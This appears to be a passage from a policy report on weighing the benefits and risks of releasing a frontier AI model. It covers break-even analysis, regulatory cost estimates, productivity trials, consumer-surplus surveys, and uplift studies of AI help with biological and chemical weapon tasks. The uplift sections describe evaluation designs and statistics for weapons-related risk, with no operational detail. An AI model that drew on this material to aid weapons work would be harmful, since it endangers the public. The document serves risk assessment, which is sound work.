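A tenfold error in the estimated benefit or loss changes the break-even probability tenfold. If the developer has overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten and underestimated the loss by the same factor, the true break-even probability is 0.001 points, a hundredth of the one it reported. For losses as large as human extinction, it is unclear whether the formula should treat the loss as an ordinary number.

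Break-even analysis gives a verdict only when the whole plausible range of added risk is above or below the break-even probability. The earlier range was 0.01 to 0.3 percentage points. If the potential loss is $10 trillion, a benefit of $100 billion a year puts the break-even probability at 1 point, so the release passes anywhere in that range. At $1 billion a year, the break-even probability is 0.01 points, the bottom of the range, and the release almost certainly fails. At $10 billion, it is 0.1 points, which is inside the range, so the analysis doesn't settle the question. It is still useful because a reviewer can now ask for evidence that the added risk is below 0.1 points instead of asking whether the model is "safe".

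The scanner rule is worthwhile if attacks would be more frequent than the break-even rate, and TSA could point to past plots. The developer instead has to show that harm would be rarer than its break-even rate, and past records are too short to show this.

### Effects left without a price

Agencies can rarely put a dollar value on every effect. Under the 2003 circular, they describe the remaining effects in words and consider whether those effects could change the conclusion. Break-even analysis helps here too. If the hypothetical model has a net benefit of $5 billion before counting any decline in users' writing skills, that decline would make the net benefit negative only if it averaged more than $100 a year for each of the 50 million users. Readers can judge whether a loss that large is plausible.

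The choice of which effects to leave unpriced can become political. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, after years of doing so. The EPA justified the change by saying that its earlier figures had given the public "false precision and confidence". Newsday reports that under President Biden, the agency had estimated as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing fine particles.

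A single figure can make an estimate look firmer than it is, as the EPA says, but the usual remedy is to publish a range. If the benefit is left out, anyone who adds up the dollar figures counts it as zero, which is less accurate than almost any number in the range. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects the agency's arguments one by one and concludes that the EPA has abandoned its own guidelines as well as OMB's. The legal scholar Dan Farber makes a broader complaint about the repeal of environmental rules. His *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) calls the EPA's claimed savings "a house of cards", and his *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) accuses agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they repeal.

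An AI developer could use the EPA's argument in its own favour by pricing the hours its users save but declining to price a catastrophe, on the grounds that any figure would be falsely precise. The total would then show a large gain and no loss.

### How the EU costed its AI Act

In 2021, the European Commission published an impact assessment of its proposed AI Act. It estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500. An organisation using such a system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission listed the main benefits, which were fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights and greater trust in AI, as "not quantifiable".

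Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had taken a worst-case cost, for firms that were doing nothing to meet the requirements, and applied it far too widely. Their institute, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's figures. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk.

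Their reply is convincing about the size of the cost. But neither side could say whether the Act was worth it, because neither had an estimate of the benefit. A break-even calculation would have helped. Even Mueller's €31 billion comes to €6.2 billion a year. The Act would break even at that cost if it lowered the yearly probability of a €10 trillion catastrophe by 0.062 percentage points, without counting the everyday harms it was mainly meant to prevent.

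The Commission's 2021 assessment also does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which became the most relevant part of the law for large developers. EU legislators added those duties in later negotiations.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 rules with their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. For rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the rest were too high about as often as too low. Much of the error in total cost came from misjudging how much a rule would achieve. A rule that removes less pollution than expected costs less, but it also does less good.

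OMB found a similar bias in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), which covers 47 rules. Agencies overestimated benefits for 19 rules and underestimated them for two. They overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, underestimated it for 14 and came within about 25% for the other 11. Neither collection of rules is a random sample, because researchers could use only rules for which somebody had later gathered data. Still, one would expect agencies to overestimate the benefits of rules they wanted to issue.

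Errors of this size would matter little in the running example. If the developer's estimate of benefits is a third too high, the true break-even probability is 0.075 percentage points instead of 0.1. The uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe is far larger, and these studies provide no guidance on it because they concern effects that people could observe afterwards. Even the scanner rule is hard to check this way, because ten years without an aircraft bombing could mean that the scanners deterred attackers or that nobody was planning an attack.

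### When the analyst is the seller

TSA spent money on scanners for years before it issued the rule that allowed them, and it took public comments only because a federal appeals court ordered it to. In 2013, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told TSA that its draft analysis "doesn't even conduct a break-even analysis" and relied on anecdotes and unspecified classified reports. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) objected that TSA had kept its analysis of risk reduction secret without justification. The final rule of 2016 did include a break-even analysis. Opponents went back to court to challenge the rule, and a brief by TSA (2016) lists several separate petitions.

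None of this would happen with a developer's net-benefit case. The company does not have to publish a draft or answer objections, and an outsider cannot ask a court to annul a release because the analysis was poor, as the European Parliament did with chromium trioxide. Public comment can achieve less than its volume suggests, however. OMB received almost 4,500 comments on its draft revision of Circular A-4, and Robinson cites a count in which only 185 were unique and had substantive content. Still, the scanner rule suggests that a few informed critics can expose a missing calculation.

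Secrecy would be harder to deal with. TSA had good reason to hide which bombs its scanners might miss, just as a developer has good reason not to publish how its model could help someone make a weapon. But secrecy also shields a weak analysis from criticism. TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), a classified risk analysis for buying the scanners, became public only after the government declassified it in April 2024, eight years after the final rule.

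Even agencies with a reviewer often produce incomplete analyses. Robinson points out that many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some have no figures for benefits at all. She is unsure how much of this is due to a lack of data or skill and how much to a fear of undermining the administration's preferred policies. She argues that good analysis takes trained judgement, yet universities rarely teach it in any depth. A developer would have to hire from the same small pool of analysts, who would be working for the company that wants to sell the model.

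The company's stake also differs from society's. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and earns $5 billion a year in profit from the hypothetical model. The catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, but the company's owners cannot lose more than $500 billion. They therefore break even at an added risk of 1 percentage point a year. Society breaks even at 0.15 points, even counting the company's profit along with the users' $10 billion as benefits. If the added risk is between the two, the release is profitable for the owners but a net loss for society as a whole.

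## Estimating benefits spread over many users

The calculations so far have used a gain of $200 a year for each user of the hypothetical model. A real developer would have to estimate that figure before release, when almost nobody outside the company has used the model. It could test the model on sample tasks, run trials, give some customers early access, survey people about the AI tools they already use, or extrapolate from its earlier models. Most of this evidence concerns AI in general or an older model, but a net-benefit case depends on what one new release would add.

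### Benchmarks built from paid work

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, are the easiest evidence to gather because they need no users, but most have no obvious dollar value. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gets closer to one by using 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. The average project took a professional 29 hours, and the whole set was worth about $144,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

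The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic released a newer model in November, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a score of 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

If those 99 projects were of average value, they would have cost clients 41.3% of the $144,000, or about $59,500. But a client who relied on the model would also pay for the attempts that failed. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt reached that limit, all 240 would cost $36,000, leaving a saving of $23,500. If spotting the failures took two extra hours per project at $50 an hour, checking would cost $24,000, slightly more than the saving.

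Part of any remaining saving would also be a transfer from freelancers to clients. But an index of past commissions leaves out projects that people would order only at a much lower price. A score of 41.3% is therefore good evidence that the model can do some valuable work, but converting it into dollars of social value requires knowing how people would use the model.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the index and 74% on GDPval. The tasks in both are self-contained and don't require workers to question clients or deal with office politics, so Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that workers will delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI will replace whole jobs.

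Having an AI grade the results could also save a developer money, but its scores may be much higher than those of human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried this, its automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Unlike a benchmark, a randomized trial measures what happens when people use the tool. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) lists customer support, software, legal analysis, writing and education among the areas that studies of generative AI now cover. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of experienced programmers. That trial measured ordinary work, though researchers also use randomized trials to measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

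*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded most of their screens.

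The outcome was the change in the time a task took, adjusted for its expected difficulty:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative result means that AI saves time. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
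| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down, so a net-benefit case built on their estimates would have counted a loss as a gain. For 100 hours of such work at $150 an hour, their estimates imply a saving of 20 hours, or $3,000, while the measured result is a loss of 19 hours, or $2,850.

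The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they were not bad at judging tasks in general. The likely difficulty is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI. Ordinary users of an AI product have the same problem.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers already knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These conditions are unusual, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers elsewhere. Earlier trials found time savings of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was also wide, from 2% to 39%. Some developers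 also said that working with AI took less effort, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

### What newer models changed

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results point towards a speed-up, though the confidence interval for each group includes zero (METR, 2026). Tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

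METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

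The trial's original finding no longer describes AI coding tools accurately, but its lesson about self-reports still holds. The second experiment raises another problem, because the more useful people find a tool, the harder it is to recruit a comparison group that will go without it.

One solution is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is close to what a net-benefit case needs because it measures the gain over a product people already have.

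However, this was only one technical task, and most of the hypothetical model's 50 million users do nothing like it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a trial as evidence about a particular combination of model, users and tasks. A developer could run trials for the model's most common uses, but each would take time and money, and the model might change before the results were ready.

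### Pilots and workplace records

In a pilot, the developer gives the model to some real customers before general release. Ideally it chooses them at random from a larger group of applicants, and the others carry on with whatever they use now. The main obstacle is the size of the benefit. Suppose the yearly value of customers' work varies with a standard deviation of $1,000. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n customers is then

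standard error = √(2 × 1,000² ÷ n)

With 800 customers in each group, the standard error is $50, which is small enough to detect a gain of $200. To measure a gain of $20 equally well, the developer would need a standard error of $5, which requires a hundred times as many customers, or 80,000 in each group.

Trying a model on one organisation's work is cheaper and gives more detail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A model below that standard can still be useful if a person corrects its work, but its value then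 depends on how long the corrections take.

Someone other than the user often has to correct an AI system's mistakes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. This does not prove a net loss, because a large percentage rise in a small number of incidents may do little harm. But a pilot that measured only the tool's users would miss these effects.

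Usage logs can also exaggerate the benefit by counting time saved on tasks that people would not have done without AI. METR (2026) estimated from the logs of seven of its technical staff that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster, but the note's author thinks their true productivity gain was substantially lower. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of 40. At $50 an hour, the apparent saving is $1,950. But if the dashboard is worth only $100 to the researcher, who would never have spent 40 hours on it, the real gain is $100 minus $50 for the hour's work, or $50.

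METR (2026) found the same gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical even of technical workers.

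### What people would accept to give up AI

Researchers can also use surveys to ask people directly how much they value a product. Consumer surplus is the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. This measure is especially useful for chatbots, because many people use them for free.

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, the researchers estimated how much users valued the tools. The average was $124.50 a month, and the median was about $11. They multiplied the average by the number of adult users in the United States:

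consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimate, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026.

Nearly half of the $124.50 average comes from the roughly 12% of people who refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute $60 of the average. If they had exaggerated and the tools were worth only $250 to them, the average would fall to about $95. If the tools were worth $1,000 to them, it would rise to about $185.

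These were answers to a hypothetical question, and the METR trial is a reason to be careful with them. Still, someone's willingness to give up a product is a better guide to its value than an estimate of hours saved, because it can include enjoyment and convenience. METR suggests making such questions more realistic by taking away some respondents' access for a month. In its own survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value of employees' work.

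The survey cannot show what any single model is worth, because the researchers asked about losing all AI tools at once. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and the researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Dividing the total in proportion to market share could overstate the value each model adds. If three equally good chatbots each had a third of the users, each would be credited with a third of the $172 billion. But if one disappeared, its users would switch to another and lose almost nothing.

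### National productivity figures

If AI makes people more productive, the gain should eventually appear in national statistics. Alex Imas's research review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* concludes that the gains found in individual studies have not yet convincingly shown up in the aggregate figures.

The gains may still be real. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, and free services add little to measured output. But even perfect statistics could not isolate one model's effect. In an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion a year, the hypothetical model's $10 billion is about 0.03% of output, too little to show in a growth figure rounded to a tenth of a percent. Investment, the business cycle and rival AI products also affect that figure.

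### Extrapolating from earlier models

Developers know a lot about the models they have already released, so they could estimate the benefits of a new one from the trend across those models. But the trend can be uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are progressing fast but also getting harder to measure.

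Progress can also be uneven. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored 15.8% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. A forecast that assumed another gain of that size would have put Fable 5.2 at about 20%, less than half its actual score.

Estimating benefit from capability is harder still. Between February and July 2026, the best published score on the index almost quadrupled, from about 4% to 15.8%. Yet Nguyen reports that the average value per user fell slightly between March and July, and that the total grew because more people used AI. Perhaps most users ask for things that older models already did well, or the newer users are less enthusiastic. Either way, a developer can't assume that benefit grows in proportion to capability.

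### Counting only the gain over the next-best product

Even a perfect estimate of what users gain from the hypothetical model would overstate the benefit of releasing it. The right figure for each user is the value of the new model minus the value of whatever that person would otherwise have used:

added benefit = sum over all users of (gain with the new model − gain with the next-best product)

In the earlier example, the next-best product gives users $180 of their $200, so the release is worth $1 billion a year, not $10 billion. If the $180 is only an average, it can hide large differences, as in this hypothetical breakdown:

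| Main use | Users | Yearly gain per user | Gain from next-best product | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and drafting | 45 million | $100 | $98 | $90 million |
| Difficult technical work | 4.5 million | $900 | $800 | $450 million |
| Work that other models do badly | 0.5 million | $2,900 | $1,980 | $460 million |
| All uses | 50 million | $200 on average | $180 on average | $1 billion |

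Everyday users receive almost half of the total gain but only 9% of what the release adds. Restricting the model to the other 5 million people would preserve $910 million of the added benefit. A developer that counted the full $200 for everyone would consider a restricted release much worse than it is.

Some evidence suggests that real models follow this pattern. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, an older and less capable model, over Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding and office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, likewise judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better for most purposes but is well worth using for long or difficult tasks. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. The next-best product can therefore be one of the developer's own, and how much better the new model is depends on the task.

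The gap also closes as rivals improve. If competitors matched the hypothetical model after three months, the release would add $250 million instead of $1 billion. A developer cannot know before release how long its lead will last.

A developer could in principle measure the added benefit during a pilot by offering customers money to go back to the next-best product for a month, and requiring some of them to do so. This would avoid the vague hypothetical question and the unrealistic comparison with having no AI. But it would not measure effects on people who aren't customers.

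### Costs to people who gain nothing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer-surplus estimate omits harm to other people. They mention addiction and loss of expertise among the possible harms. Job loss is the most studied harm, and the evidence for it is strongest for young workers.

*Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The researchers attribute the decline to AI, arguing that it can automate entry-level tasks more easily.

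It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. Hamel and Zanini cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that conditions for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI began to worsen before ChatGPT came out. AI may still have made the decline worse. Imas also mentions studies that found no change in wages or hours worked from AI use.

Freelancers may lose income without losing their occupation. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Qualifications and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients gain some of what freelancers lose. There is also new work, as OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds larger budgets for projects related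 to AI.

Suppose the hypothetical model leads firms to hire 20,000 fewer young people for a year, and each person not hired loses $30,000 after counting earnings from other work, for a total loss of $600 million. The firms' savings on wages are already part of the users' gain, so the developer has to subtract the workers' loss. This would reduce a benefit of $10 billion by only 6%, but it would reduce the $1 billion that the release adds by 60%.

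The developer must also measure costs relative to the next-best product. If rival models would have eliminated 18,000 of those jobs anyway, the release is responsible for only 2,000 of them, so its cost falls to $60 million and the net gain rises from $400 million to $940 million. The employment studies cannot show how many jobs rival models would have eliminated, because they compare occupations by their exposure to AI as a whole.

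## Measuring how much a system adds to misuse risk

Misuse is harder to measure than harms from intended use, such as job losses, because the people who would attempt a serious attack are rare and do not volunteer for research. Researchers instead run uplift studies, in which ordinary volunteers attempt tasks that resemble parts of an attack. The design of these studies is adapted from productivity trials. Most of them concern biological and chemical weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

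### How an uplift study works

Researchers begin with a threat, such as a lone attacker with little scientific training, and recruit participants with a similar level of skill. They assign the participants, ideally at random, to a treatment group that can use the AI system or a control group that usually has the internet without AI. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so both groups attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. Graders score the results, preferably without knowing who used AI. A decision rule, fixed beforehand, specifies how large a difference between the groups would count as dangerous. Without one, a developer could see the results and then choose a limit that its model passes.

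Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 6% of people with AI complete a task, compared with 4% of people without it, the uplift is the ratio of the two rates, 1.5. If only people with AI succeed, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as the most serious warning, because AI has given people an ability they lacked. They also recommend testing the AI system on its own to find out whether the human contributes anything.

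### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real laboratory, run for the research group Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

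Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, which may be more than a member of the public could get from them.

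The main outcome was completing all three core tasks in the sequence. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Most of the secondary results, however, favored the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In one of those four, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps as well, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

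Because so few people finished the core sequence, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the raw result by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. For the core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

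Pooling makes better use of limited data, but the team did not plan this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main test. The 1.42 figure also describes a single task, and an attacker would have to complete a series of them.

### Too few successes to detect an effect

A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. The Active Site team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. Forecasters the team surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

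Because five people in the internet group succeeded, 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That is about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold increase over the internet group's rate, the trial would have needed roughly 1,200 people in each group.

A developer therefore cannot cite "no significant difference" as proof that its model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit set in advance, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. The Active Site results would exclude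 a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one, so whether the trial is reassuring depends on the limit chosen.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten staff members at Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a standard laboratory task, five with AI and five without. Three people with AI and one without succeeded at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The researchers concluded that people and circumstances vary too much for hypothesis testing, and that studies should focus on observing how AI helps. Such observation can show a developer where to place a safeguard, but a net-benefit case needs an estimate of the added risk, and five people per group are too few to provide one.

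### Studies on screen and on paper

Studies that don't involve a laboratory can collect more data from each participant, and one of them found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and programming tasks from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI.

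Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers could not rule out secret use of AI in the control group, which would have made the measured effect too small. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so participants were not making full use of them.

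*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack scenarios. One group never had Amazon's unreleased model, a second had it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with its help. Amazon could therefore distinguish the model's effect on writing a plan from its effect on improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

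Under the decision rule, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once, and it had to equal at least a tenth of the measure's range. The same measure had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, repeated the tests, and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

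Amazon's rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss real dangers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide risks, and they suggest reporting results with and without the corrections. When the measure is a probability, the size requirement of a tenth of the range means ten percentage points, so a rise in the chance of success from 1% to 9% would not count, even though it multiplies the expected damage by nine.

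Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of plans for the biological scenarios and 69% for the chemical ones, but neither field met Amazon's standard for material uplift. A developer that tested only the quality of its model's answers would not have learned that the model fell short of this standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings of how well they would work are expert guesses.

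### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers publish the results of their own uplift trials in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, a trial Anthropic published in May 2025 found an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. The company responded with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, considers two threats. In the first, people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help them, and applies strong safeguards anyway. In the second, expert-backed teams create new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. To test whether the model could help with this, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates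 to construct catastrophic scenarios with it. Their plans all had critical shortcomings, while specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold for the second threat partly on this result.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This baseline is useful for estimating how much danger AI has added since then, but the result is not directly comparable to benefits measured against the next-best product.

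Later trials also had few participants. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that a newer model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. Most of the evidence came from people testing the model, and the review warns that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. A few experts can find a serious weakness in a plan, but they cannot show how often a larger group of attackers would overcome it.

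### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completed laboratory work | 0.79 for the core sequence; pooled estimate of 1.42 per task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on a computer | 4.16 |
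| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Internet search | Expert ratings of written plans | Material uplift in one field of four |
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | Biology PhD graduates | Specialists' plans | Feasibility of written scenarios | No plan without critical shortcomings |

An AI system can more easily help someone answer questions about laboratory work than do the work itself. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a movement that is difficult to describe. Many safety assessments rely on this gap, on the assumption that a novice with only written instructions will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice.

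Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this assumption creates a false sense of security. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the internet group taught themselves a manual task that the researchers had expected to be difficult for this reason. On another task, the main obstacle was that the models often recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct that gap in knowledge without teaching anyone a manual skill.

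The control group's success rate also limits the ratio. If 55.3% of people succeed without AI, the uplift cannot exceed 1.81 even if everyone succeeds with it. An uplift of 4.16 is possible only when the control group scores below about 24%. Differences in task difficulty may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Participants' skill with AI matters too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photos could have helped the model spot mistakes. But the people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at the one task with enough data to check. More practice with AI might have helped, or the models might already have contributed all they could.

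The laboratory result is more relevant than the ratio of 4.16 for estimating the damage from physical attacks. The ratio applies to one part of an attack, and that study does not show how much of the gain would carry over to a laboratory.

### How quickly a result ages

The Active Site participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues published their findings in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as a striking leap over its previous best model. METR's programming trials show how much such progress can change a finding, since an initial slowdown apparently became a speed-up within a year.

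Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report nevertheless cited the figure of 1.42. He worries less about modest acceleration than about AI letting people do things they could not reasonably have done before. The ratio is a poor measure of this change because it becomes unstable when almost nobody in the control group succeeds.

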